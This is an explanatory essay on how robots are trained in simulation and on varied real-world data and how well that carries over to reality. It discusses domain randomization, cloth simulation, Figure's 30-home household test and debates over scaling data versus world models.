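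Actuator models apply the same idea to motors. Engineers record the commands a motor receives and the torque it delivers, train a network to predict the torque from the commands, and use the network in the simulator in place of an ideal motor. When torque measurements are unavailable, the lecture suggests learning the correction by trial and error until the simulated robot follows the recorded motion. Like learned simulators, these corrections are reliable only in conditions close to their training data.

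Engineers can also build a simulated copy of one particular place. They recover the shapes of objects from images, infer which parts slide or turn on hinges, assign masses and friction, and render the scene from new viewpoints. A photograph shows a drawer's shape but not how stiffly it opens. Aljalbout and colleagues find that methods for inferring moving parts still leave a considerable gap. *DEXTERA* (2026) reconstructs scenes from a single image. Movements replayed on physical robots succeeded in 343 of 390 trials, but policies trained only on the simulated data succeeded in 16% to 37% of real attempts on average, depending on the learning method. Accurate physics was not enough for the policies because they had to choose movements from camera images instead of repeating fixed ones.

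### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomization accepts that no single simulator is right. Before each episode, the computer draws the simulator's settings at random. They can include friction, mass, motor delay, lighting and the colours of surfaces. If $\xi$ stands for one complete set of settings and $p(\xi)$ for the distribution they come from, training looks for the policy with the best average result:

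$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}_\xi}(\pi)\big]$$

The hope is that reality resembles one of the many simulated worlds closely enough for the policy to work there too.

Suppose the simulated tabletop has a friction coefficient of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, and training penalizes the square of the miss. The best single push then starts the block at 2.15 m/s. The table shows how far the block slides with this push and with the two alternatives.

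| Real friction | Fixed push (2.21 m/s) | Randomized push (2.15 m/s) | Adaptive policy, second push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.625 m | 0.592 m | 0.500 m |
| 0.5 | 0.500 m | 0.473 m | 0.500 m |
| 0.6 | 0.417 m | 0.394 m | 0.500 m |

Randomization reduces the largest miss from 12.5 to 10.6 centimetres. No single starting speed suits all three tables, so training can only find a compromise, and the push is no longer exactly right on any of them. The robot would do far better if it could keep a finger on the block and push slowly until a camera showed the block at the mark. That method works at any friction, so randomized training would favour it.

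Someone also has to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, they may exclude the real table, and if they are too wide, the task may become too hard to learn. Automatic domain randomization starts with little variation and widens the ranges as the policy succeeds. Other methods use real recordings to decide which settings are plausible. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compared several approaches on a robot hand. With plain randomization, a policy that moved objects from place to place succeeded in 93.2% of simulated attempts and 71.5% of real ones. The real success rate was 78.2% with automatic randomization and 92.3% with the paper's own method, in which a large pretrained model guides the randomization. The policy trained with that method also used additional kinds of sensing, so its gain over the other two does not come from randomization alone.

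Varying the simulated scenes can matter more than matching one real scene perfectly. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk to a table and handle objects there. The robot succeeded about as often after training on 100 simulated demonstrations (43.3%) as after training on 100 real ones (46.7%). With 800 simulated demonstrations covering more starting positions, table locations and objects, it succeeded in 69% of attempts in settings that the real demonstrations did not cover, compared with 23% after training on the 100 real ones.

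Simulated camera images need randomization as much as simulated physics does. In *SimWeaver* (June 2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to handle cloth and plastic bags. They found that three cameras of the same model, with identical settings, gave visibly different colour casts, and one camera's red channel drifted by 29 units on a 255-unit scale within five seconds. They varied the colours in the simulated images over the ranges they had measured. Without this step, the robot's real-world success rate fell to zero on all five tasks.

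Simulated tests may not reveal which parts of a training method matter in reality. *SimRetract* (2026) trained a robot arm to take over a retractor (an instrument that holds a surgical wound open) from a surgeon's hand. The full system grasped it in 94% of simulated attempts and 90% of 50 real ones. When the researchers removed a mask that marks the instrument in the image, simulated success fell by 6 percentage points and real success by 68. An engineer with only the simulated results might have dropped the mask to save effort.

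### Adapting from recent experience

A policy can do better than a compromise if it can infer the physical conditions it is in, but a real robot cannot directly measure the floor's friction. The usual solution has two training phases, both in simulation. First, engineers train a teacher policy that receives the true friction, masses and contact forces along with the robot's ordinary observations. Then they train a student policy, the only one that will run on the real robot, to choose the same actions using only what that robot can sense, including a record of the last few moments. The student can use this record to infer the hidden settings. For example, if a leg moves further than its command would normally take it, the ground may be soft.

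In one variant, rapid motor adaptation, the student learns to estimate a compact description of the hidden conditions, which the policy then uses. Another trains a single policy with a critic, a network that predicts future reward. The critic receives the hidden settings during training, and the robot does not need it afterwards. *Dex-One2Many* (2026) combines such a critic with randomized mass and friction, noisy object positions and delayed observations. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) uses DAgger to train a student that receives depth images instead of exact object positions. The student succeeded in 17 of 25 grasps on a real arm with a hand that the original simulated policy had never controlled.

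To adapt to the block's friction, the policy needs a measured result and a second try. It pushes at 2.21 m/s, measures a distance of 0.625 metres and infers a friction coefficient of 0.4. Its second push, at 1.98 m/s, is correct. If the camera overstates the first distance by 1 centimetre, the block stops about 8 millimetres short on the second push. If the table ends after 0.6 metres, the block falls off on the first push, and somebody has to pick it up before the policy can try again. A wine glass would break in the fall, so the policy couldn't try again.

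A walking robot needs almost no extra setup to measure its results and try again, because its joint sensors measure every step and the next step is another try. Robots that handle objects often need more setup. In *From Prediction to Action* (2026), a robot shapes rope-like objects whose stiffness it does not know in advance. After every action, it lets go and moves back to a fixed position where its camera can see the whole object, then chooses its next action.

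Adaptation also assumes that the hidden property stays the same long enough for the estimate to be useful. If someone wipes the table between the two pushes, the inferred friction is out of date. And a student trained only on friction between 0.4 and 0.6 may infer the wrong value for a table with a friction of 0.1.

### Mixing simulated and real data

Joint training, or co-training, feeds one policy with demonstrations from both worlds. *HyperSim* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimizes as

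$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the policy imitates one set of demonstrations, and $\alpha$ is the probability of drawing an example from simulation. Real demonstrations are usually scarce, so without such a weight the simulated ones would swamp them.

This method assumes that the simulated and real demonstrations mostly agree. Suppose that the simulated demonstrations start the block at 2.21 m/s, the real ones start it at 1.98 m/s, and nothing in the images distinguishes them. If the two sets have equal weight and the policy is trained with a squared error, it learns the average, 2.10 m/s, and the real block slides 0.56 metres. If the images do differ, the policy can learn the right push for each setting while sharing what the two have in common, such as how to find the block. This sharing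 seems to help in practice. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) tested two robots on six tasks and found that adding existing simulated data consistently improved on real data alone. The method still requires someone to record the real demonstrations.

### Early successes with legs, drones and a robot hand

Several of these methods have worked on ANYmal, a four-legged robot from Switzerland. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Hwangbo and colleagues trained an actuator model on less than four minutes of recorded motion and used it to train walking policies in simulation. The real robot reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) used the teacher-student method. The student had no camera and relied on the recent history of its joint and body-motion sensors. It had trained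 only on rigid simulated ground, yet it walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water.

Residual models have worked at high speed in drone racing. Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), first trained a policy in simulation, then used recordings of real flights to model errors in the simulated forces on the drone and in the drone's estimate of its own position. They finished the training in the corrected simulator. The drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time, on a course it had practised in simulation with gates in known places.

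OpenAI's robot hand was a prominent early attempt to transfer object handling from simulation to reality. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a five-fingered hand turned a block to a series of target positions after roughly 100 years of simulated practice. The policy had a memory, so it could adapt to the hand during an attempt. With randomized training, it reached a median of 13 targets in a row before dropping the block or getting stuck, compared with zero without randomization. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI used automatic randomization to train the hand to turn the faces of a cube, while a conventional program decided which face to turn. The hand completed 60% of attempts that needed 15 face turns, but only 20% of attempts at the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. Dropping the cube ended the attempt, so longer solutions were more likely to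 fail.

### Walking robots in 2026

Training in simulation is now the standard way to teach robots to walk. Kai Williams, writing in Understanding AI, reports that practically every company making humanoid robots uses it. The company Skild trained a policy for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the policy could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

*SSR* (2026) reports the longest test, in which a humanoid walked 1.3 kilometres through an industrial park in 40 minutes. It crossed stairs, platforms, rough ground and grassy slopes without a reset or a misstep, and with no training on the real robot. In other tests it stayed upright on a perforated metal floor, a slippery trolley and loose pallets, none of which had appeared in its training. Precise footing also carries over, at least indoors. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids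 on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a humanoid with a depth camera completed 37 of 40 crossings of stepping stones, stairs, gaps and narrow beams. It has not been tested on unstructured ground outdoors.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute task. The software layer that keeps the robot balanced was trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments, by imitating over 1,000 hours of human motion. Figure does not say that the layer that uses cameras and touch sensors to control the hands was trained entirely in simulation.

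### Handling objects in 2026

Simulation alone can also teach robots to handle rigid objects. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, trained models on 1.7 million demonstrations that planning programs generated in simulated houses. The main one is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements. In 120 real-world attempts to pick up objects and put them somewhere else, it succeeded 79.2% of the time. π0.5, a well-known model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded 39.2% of the time. The two models have different architectures, so the training data may not explain the whole difference. However, a simulation-trained copy of an older model, π0, also did much better than π0 itself.

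Ranjay Krishna, who helped lead the project, told Williams that the team had bet on large amounts of diversity to overcome the sim-to-real gap. The paper's experiments support a narrower conclusion. For policies trained only to pick up objects, more demonstrations improved success on the real robot. Adding more kinds of object soon stopped helping, and adding more simulated houses made little difference. Each test used only 30 real attempts, and each house already had several rooms, so the tests could have missed a modest effect.

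Opening doors was harder. A specialist policy opened 77.7% of simulated doors, but a real mobile robot opened only 2 of 9. It failed to grasp the handle in five attempts, and hardware faults contributed to the poor result.

Cloth used to be a clear case where simulators failed. In *FabricBench*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the movement a real robot used to grasp, hold and release a T-shirt, then replayed it 45 times in each of several simulators. In one popular simulator, the fingers passed through the cloth and almost never gripped it. In two others, the cloth stayed stuck to the fingers after they opened. None of the three completed a single replay correctly. Friction was part of the problem. Many simulators let an object slip slowly in what should be a firm grip. Engineers compensate by raising the friction, but then the cloth won't come off the fingers. After the team rewrote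 the contact rules to prevent this slipping, all 45 replays succeeded.

They then trained π0.5 on 200 simulated demonstrations for each of six tasks and ran the resulting policies on a real robot, where π0.5 had failed every attempt before this training.

| Task | Success in simulation (50 attempts) | Success on the real robot (20 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift silk | 98% | 70% |
| Pack a snack into a bag | 92% | 85% |
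| Flatten silk | 86% | 65% |
| Flatten a T-shirt | 82% | 55% |
| Carry a bag | 66% | 50% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 36% | 35% |

In June, the same research group had reported better results from the SimWeaver experiments, in which a robot trained on 200 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded in 105 of 115 real attempts, including 21 of 23 at folding a T-shirt. Differences in the starting positions, the definition of a successful fold or the simulator could explain why the success rate was 91% in June and 35% in November. The higher rate does not mean that robots can fold any T-shirt.

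Simulated training gave the June robot an advantage in unfamiliar conditions. It still grasped silk in every attempt when the texture, lighting or orientation changed. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 13% of attempts when the texture changed, 70% when the lighting changed and 9% when the orientation changed. Only the simulated training had included varied textures and lighting, which would have taken a lot of work to arrange on a real table.

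In the SimWeaver tests, a policy that used depth data failed all five of the June tasks on the real robot. The researchers attribute this to the cameras, which measured depth badly on black grippers and shiny fabric. Aljalbout and colleagues give the common advice to use depth images rather than colour images because depth is easier to simulate, but this helps only if the real sensor works on the objects in question.

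Results elsewhere vary widely. In *Right-Side-Out* (2025), Yu, Ma and colleagues trained a robot in simulation to turn clothes the right way out, and it succeeded in up to 81.3% of real attempts. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average success rate of 35% after about 800 simulated demonstrations per task. *Instant-Fold* (2026), another cloth-folding study, attributes its real-world failures partly to inaccurate simulated physics, but also to the robot's limited reach and an arm that blocked the camera's view.

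### Is walking easier because the floor is easy to simulate?

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) offers a simple explanation for why robots walk well but handle objects badly. A floor does not change in response to the robot, so it is easy to simulate. A hammer shifts in the hand, and if the simulated forces are slightly wrong, the robot can learn a grip that works only in simulation. Lee believes that most valuable physical work resembles hammering. For such work, companies must record human demonstrations or let robots learn on the job. Both are slow and expensive, so Lee does not expect general-purpose robots to be ready for wide commercial use in the next few years.

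Lee gives folding a T-shirt as an example of a task that engineers cannot replicate in a training environment, yet policies trained only in simulation have folded real T-shirts. The FabricBench scores also suggest that the reality gap is not always the main obstacle. Folding had the lowest real success rate of the six tasks but also the smallest drop from simulation, from 36% to 35%, so the policy was bad at folding in both settings. Policies also did poorly within simulation when T-shirts started out more crumpled than in training. Six different policies flattened 70% to 92% of simulated shirts with one folded sleeve, but only 6% to 14% of shirts with deep random folds. Both tests used the same simulator, so wrong physics cannot explain the drop.

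The hammer is a weaker example than it looks. It comes from a 2017 experiment in simulation. According to Williams, the virtual robot could not learn to hammer from a reward for success alone, because random movements almost never drive in a nail. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours but held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and had a better grip. The awkward grip might well have failed on a real robot, but the main difficulty was learning the task. *Sim2Real Robot Learning* similarly notes that rewards are fairly simple to define for walking but hard to define for skilled handling.

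Walking policies can also work on ground that moves. The pallets in the SSR tests could move, and the mud under ANYmal gave way, although neither policy had trained on such ground, so the robots did not need an accurate simulation of the floor. Walking may transfer better than grasping because it offers constant feedback and many chances to correct an error. A foot that lands two centimetres off target usually does no harm, and the next step can restore balance, but a gripper with the same error may miss the silk or knock over the glass.

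Some roboticists also suspect that control methods are part of the problem. People regulate the force they apply when they handle objects, and engineers have known for 40 years how to make a robot arm press gently, as if it had a spring in it. A roboticist told Quanta Magazine (2026) that learned policies seldom use this kind of control. Simulating touch takes a lot of computation, which may be one reason. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) approximates touch from the distances between surfaces, which takes less computation, and reports that a five-fingered hand trained this way could regulate its grip in reality without further training.

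Lee's argument still holds for much of the work people want robots to do. Even with the improved cloth simulator, success at lifting silk fell by 28 points on the real robot. MolmoB0T used only rigid and hinged objects because simulators handle those well, and it describes cloth, food, liquids and tight insertions as open problems. Most of the experts Williams spoke to are less optimistic about simulation than Krishna. But better simulators extend what can carry over to reality, as cloth shows, so an object that is hard to simulate today may not stay that way.

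### Does the argument extend to office work?

Lee applies the same idea to jobs done on computers. A Go program can practise against itself because the game's rules are exact. Programming languages also have exact rules, and one of them, Lean, lets a computer check mathematical proofs. In Go, programming and mathematics, the skills learned in training therefore carry over almost unchanged. Lee argues that almost every other office profession depends on clients, colleagues and the wider world, which are nearly impossible to simulate, so AI will replace these workers more slowly.

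The analogy combines two problems. Simulated clients may not react as real ones do, which is the dynamics gap, and the quality of legal work can be hard to measure. A lawyer's draft contract has the same words in training and in use, but its weaknesses may appear only in a dispute years later. A perfect simulation of the lawyer's computer would not shorten that wait. Even programming has some of this measurement problem, as METR's finding about rejected repairs shows.

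A simulation of people also may not need to be accurate to be useful. Aljalbout and colleagues describe research in which models that were accurate mainly around good behaviour led to better control than models that were equally accurate everywhere. The coding agent in SWE-World improved with feedback that a language model had merely predicted. Varied simulated clients might help an office agent in the same way, or they might all share the same unrealistic habits. Lee's evidence is that AI has changed programming and mathematics much more than other professions. This fits the argument, but slow adoption or the difficulty of judging results could also explain it, and Lee reports no experiment that separates these explanations.

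## Does varied real-world data make robots work in unfamiliar places?

Companies that want robots to work in homes can also record what people and robots do in real homes instead of using a simulator. They hope that a robot that has learned from enough kitchens will find little that is unfamiliar in a new one. Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds general-purpose models for robots, says in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects.

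Tests in unfamiliar homes show how far a robot can get without practising in the new place.

### How vision-language-action models learn

Many household robots now run a vision-language-action model. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from web pages to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then train it on demonstrations. Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0.5*, give the usual aim of this training:

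$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_t$ is what the cameras and joint sensors show at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the short sequence of movements that follows. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the network gives a higher probability to the demonstrator's movements. This is behaviour cloning, so the model may learn little about recovering from its own mistakes.

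Most demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the images and commands. The recordings match the robot exactly, but each hour of data takes a person and a robot at least an hour to collect, and somebody has to take the robot to every new place.

Video of people doing chores is much easier to collect, but it contains no robot commands. One solution is to estimate each hand's path in three dimensions and train the model to predict that path as if it were a gripper's. The match is imperfect because hands and grippers differ in shape, strength and reach. Pictures and text from the web contain no movements, but they can teach a model what a drying rack looks like.

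π0.5 combines several of these sources. Black and colleagues recorded about 400 hours of wheeled robots with arms doing chores in real homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, including other kinds of robot and the web. The model makes each decision in two parts:

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H},\hat{\ell}\mid o_t,\ell)=\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\hat{\ell})\;\pi_\theta(\hat{\ell}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

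When told to clean the kitchen, the model first writes out a smaller task, such as picking up a plate, and then chooses movements for it. Web data and spoken advice from human supervisors help it choose tasks, while recordings from other robots help it choose movements. The robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, working for 10 to 15 minutes at a time.

Human video may help more once a model has been trained on a lot of varied robot data. Physical Intelligence trained several models on the same human video after different amounts of robot training. The models' internal representations of human and robot recordings were very different after little or no robot training, but overlapped when that training was large and varied. In one test, the robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons, and only the human video showed how to sort them by colour.

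In an interview that Jiqizhixin (机器之心) reported in *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗* (2026), Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, says that a model may be better at absorbing knowledge from other sources once it has gained a basic understanding of the physical world from real robot data. The robot company Figure has tried the opposite order, starting with human video and adding the robot's tasks afterwards.

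### More places or more hours?

Suppose a company can record for 400 hours, either all in one kitchen or for four hours in each of 100 kitchens. After a few days in one kitchen, new recordings mostly repeat the same handles, worktop and light. The model can also learn shortcuts that fail in the next home, such as reaching to the left of the fridge for the sink. With 100 kitchens, a shortcut that works in one will raise the error in others, so training favours habits that work in all of them.

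Kyle Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that adding web pages to language models' training data worked because, once engineers had removed duplicates, almost every page contained something new. Another hour of data from the same robot in the same room may not add anything new.

To test the effect of variety, Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on household recordings from between 3 and 104 locations. They chose the amount of training to give each version the same number of distinct examples, so any difference between versions came from the variety of places. Average performance on chores such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed generally improved with more locations. With 104 locations, the robot did about as well in unfamiliar test rooms as a version trained on recordings from those rooms.

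This is strong evidence that varied training data can replace practice in the new place. However, the scores gave credit for partly finished chores, so a robot could match the one it was compared with without finishing reliably. The household recordings were also not enough on their own, since versions that skipped the first phase of training, which used data from other robots and the web, did much worse even with recordings from the test rooms.

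Training in more places does not always help. In the MolmoB0T experiments, adding simulated houses made little difference to how well a robot picked up objects. This may be because picking up a cup depends mostly on the cup and the few centimetres around it, whereas clearing a kitchen requires the robot to find the sink. The two projects also used different data and robots, which could also explain their different results.

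Figure has built its data collection around variety. Its *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people to film themselves doing tasks at home or in businesses. In four months, they uploaded more than 16 million videos from 108 countries. Each 1,000 hours of video contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. Software discards clips that are too similar to ones already accepted and rebalances the rest so that common chores do not dominate.

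### Figure's test in 30 homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure's founder, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent its humanoid robots to work there without new training. Figure published the results in *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed, which all require walking, looking around and using both hands.

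"Zero-shot" referred to both the homes and the objects. Park (2026) explains in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a detailed Korean summary, that Figure had collected no data in the 30 homes. The toys, towels and bedding were also absent from the recordings used to teach the chores. An AI model searched those recordings for matching objects, and people reviewed the results. The beds, sofas and folding surfaces belonged to the homes.

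The robots had already trained on the chores in the test. Figure first trained Helix 2.5 on Index, its collection of human video, then trained a separate version for each chore on recordings from other places. Each version stayed fixed throughout the test. Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* that no tested chore made up more than 1.90% of the Index data. That is a small share of a huge collection. At Figure's reported upload rate of 30 minutes of video per second, 1.90% of one day's uploads would be about 820 hours before filtering, twice as much as all the household recordings from mobile robots used to train π0.5.

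Before each attempt, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels without arranging them and messed up the beds. The robot had one minute for each toy, pillow and side of the duvet, and three minutes for each towel. Partial success earned no credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. ifanr (爱范儿) reported in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) that the evaluation was blind.

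Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a model that had the same design and the same recordings of the chores, but no training on Index. Park gives the counts:

| Chore | What the robot had to finish | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Fold towels | Fold all four and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
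| Make the bed | Place two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet, and spread it flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Training on human video made the robot more than six times as likely to finish a chore in a home it had never entered. Figure's text gives the lower overall success rate as 9%, although 35 successes in 420 attempts is 8.3%, but the difference hardly affects the comparison.

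The comparison cannot show whether the amount of video or its variety was responsible for the improvement, because Index added a lot of both. The model without Index was also a weak baseline, because it started from random weights and learned only from recordings of the chores. Most vision-language-action models, including Figure's earlier Helix 02, start from a network already trained on web data. The test therefore shows that pretraining on human video is far better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than the usual pretraining on web data.

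### What does a 56% success rate mean?

GeekPark's (极客公园) *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports two of the critical responses from Figure's competitors. Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires both generalization and reliability. Helix 2.5 failed 183 times, and a home may contain fragile objects, children and pets. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoid robots, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but saw them as proof that imitation learning does not generalize. In his view, a robot generalizes only if it works every time in a new place.

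Ensslen's definition combines how often the robot succeeds with how much worse it does because the place is new. Figure's comparison with Helix 02 offers some evidence on the second. According to Tencent Technology, an earlier Helix 02 policy learned a chore from recordings made in the place where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate in unfamiliar homes with half as much data for the chore. Much of Helix 2.5's failure rate may therefore have little to do with the homes being new. But the two models learned in different ways, so a direct test would also run Helix 2.5 in a familiar home.

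The strict scoring also makes the robot look worse at single movements than it is. If each toy had the same chance of reaching the basket, independently of the others, a 40% chance of putting away 14 toys would imply a success rate of about 94% per toy:

$$0.94^{14}\approx 0.42$$

The same calculation for four towels gives about 89% per towel. Real errors are not independent, though, since a badly lit room can spoil every attempt to pick something up. The robot could also correct some mistakes, and it stepped back when it stood in the wrong place and went around the bed to reach the other side.

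Sunday Robotics reports that its model folded clothes in 778 of 785 autonomous attempts, or 99.1%. GeekPark warns against comparing this directly with Figure's result, because each attempt involved a single garment. If attempts are independent, a robot with a 99.1% success rate would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time, still far above Figure's 62% for towels. But Figure's robot also had to put the towels in a basket, and it worked in homes it had never seen, which could explain part of the gap.

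The homes may not represent the full range either. GeekPark's reporter thought they still looked like well-lit show homes, though the robot had successes in all 30. The robot attempted each chore fewer than five times per home on average, which is too few to show which kinds of home cause trouble.

### Learning from practice

Robots can become more reliable by training on more demonstrations or by attempting the task and learning from the results. Physical Intelligence used the second method for π\*0.6, a model it introduced in November 2025. The company first trained the model on demonstrations, then had the robot attempt tasks with it. When the robot was about to fail, a person could take over and correct it. At the end of each attempt, a person recorded whether it had succeeded.

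An attempt can contain both good and bad movements, so a single score at the end does not show which to repeat. To find out, the engineers trained a second network to predict how many steps remained before success. Each step costs one point, and failure brings a large penalty. If $V(o_t)$ is the predicted total from time $t$ onwards and $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, the advantage of the next $N$ steps is

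$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t).$$

For example, suppose the network predicts that a robot will finish folding a cardboard box in 40 steps, so $V=-40$. Ten steps later, it predicts that the robot needs only 25 more. The advantage is $-10-25+40=5$, because the predicted number of remaining steps fell by 15 in ten steps. If the box had slipped and the prediction had risen to 60 more steps, the advantage would be $-10-60+40=-30$.

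Movements then get a positive label if their advantage is above a threshold and a negative label otherwise. Human corrections are always labeled positive. The model learns to produce movements that match a given label, and engineers set the label to positive when the robot is deployed. The robot can therefore learn from failed attempts without learning to repeat them. As with DAgger, the corrections also show it how to recover from situations its own mistakes have caused.

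On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and a third assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

These results support the second explanation for failure, that agents need chances to practise. The tasks also suit practice, since a person can immediately see whether a box is folded properly and, if it isn't, hand the robot another piece of cardboard. Predictable workplaces offer similar advantages. Before its homes test, Figure ran Helix 02 on a logistics task for 200 hours without human control, but the model had learned from data collected where it would work.

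Physical Intelligence's π0.7 extends the use of labels by training on examples that include detailed descriptions of how to do a task, images of what the next stage should look like and notes about the recorded attempt. These labels let the model use recordings that would otherwise be confusing. If two people open a drawer in different ways, for example, the model can use a description to identify which way to imitate. The company reports that π0.7 can operate various kitchen appliances in unfamiliar places and recombine skills to do new tasks.

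One robot running π0.7 folded laundry even though no robot of that type had done so in the training data. Other robots in the data had folded laundry, so the new element was the combination of robot and task. When a person gives the model detailed instructions for an unfamiliar appliance, that person does part of the planning, so the robot's success is weaker evidence of what it could work out alone. The π0.7 results cover more kinds of unfamiliarity than new homes and objects, but they do not show that a robot can learn any household task by itself.

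### Is more data enough?

Figure believes that its remaining failures are largely a problem of scale, and it plans to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing within a year. It bases this belief partly on an experiment in which it trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the last on eight times as much as the first. Each doubling of the data reduced the model's error in predicting the robot's next movement. Figure used the first three results to predict the fourth, with an error of 0.54% of the total change.

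The pattern resembles the scaling laws of language models, which relate a model's prediction error to its size and to the amount of data and computing power used to train it. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Brian Potter (2026) describes how developers of language models have relied on this kind of steady improvement. Their training sets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and the largest now contain tens of trillions of tokens, or fragments of text. In *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, Nick Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the founders of Dexory, which makes warehouse robots, think robotics lags behind because it lacks data.

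Figure's curve shows that prediction error fell, but not that robots finished more chores. A policy can predict most movements more accurately and still drop the towel at a critical moment. The curve is still encouraging, because another research group, using more than 20,000 hours of human video, found a strong correlation between prediction error and success on real robots. But Figure has reported success rates only for training with none of the Index data and with all of it. Those two results aren't enough to tell whether eight times more video would raise the success rate from 56% to 60% or to 95%.

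Vedder expects robotics to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and then trial and error in simulation. On this view, more demonstrations teach a robot what to do, and practice makes it reliable. But Levine argues that the field has to find the right thing to scale. Jiqizhixin also quotes Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, who thinks a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT is two or three years away, or five to ten if progress is poor.

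Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, instead argues that data should teach robots how objects behave, so that they can predict the results of several possible actions and choose the best one. Small children learn this without thousands of demonstrations of each chore. In 2025, LeCun said at MIT that no humanoid robot company knew how to make its robots smart enough to be generally useful. Cristian Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models, which predict how the world will change, at a start-up called AMI.

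Meta tested this approach in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), while LeCun worked there. Assran and colleagues trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict missing parts of a scene. They then taught it how a robot arm's actions change the camera image, using less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, the system searched for actions whose predicted outcome matched it. In two laboratories that had supplied no training data, the arm picked up and placed objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. The system needed far fewer robot recordings than π0.5, but it did much simpler tasks and took about 16 seconds to plan each action.

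Both sides therefore rely on enormous amounts of video, but they disagree about whether a robot should learn to copy movements or to predict their consequences. No test has compared the two approaches on the same household chores, so the results so far do not settle the question. Helix 2.5 shows that imitation can carry over to new homes more often than a strong reading of LeCun's criticism would suggest, though a better method could still reduce its failure rate.

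Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, warns that people assume more about a dancing humanoid than about a robot arm that makes the same movements, according to Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026). His warning is a reason not to treat demonstrations as evidence of general ability, but it has little bearing on whether more training data would help. Counted attempts in 30 homes are much better evidence than a video of one success.

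Varied video may also lack some of the information a robot needs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that humanoids make economic sense only if they can handle objects as well as people do, and he doubts that video can teach them this. Human hands contain thousands of touch sensors, while a video of someone opening a jar shows how the fingers move but not how hard they press. A robot trained on more of this video would still have to infer the forces, but it could measure them by practicing with touch sensors.

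Other facts are specific to one home. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World* gives the example of dishes that are not dishwasher-safe, which differ between households and change over time. Training in other homes can teach a robot that such dishes exist and what they often look like, but someone has to tell it that a particular mug was a gift and must be washed by hand, or it will learn this only after ruining the mug.

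## What can an agent learn when mistakes cannot be undone?

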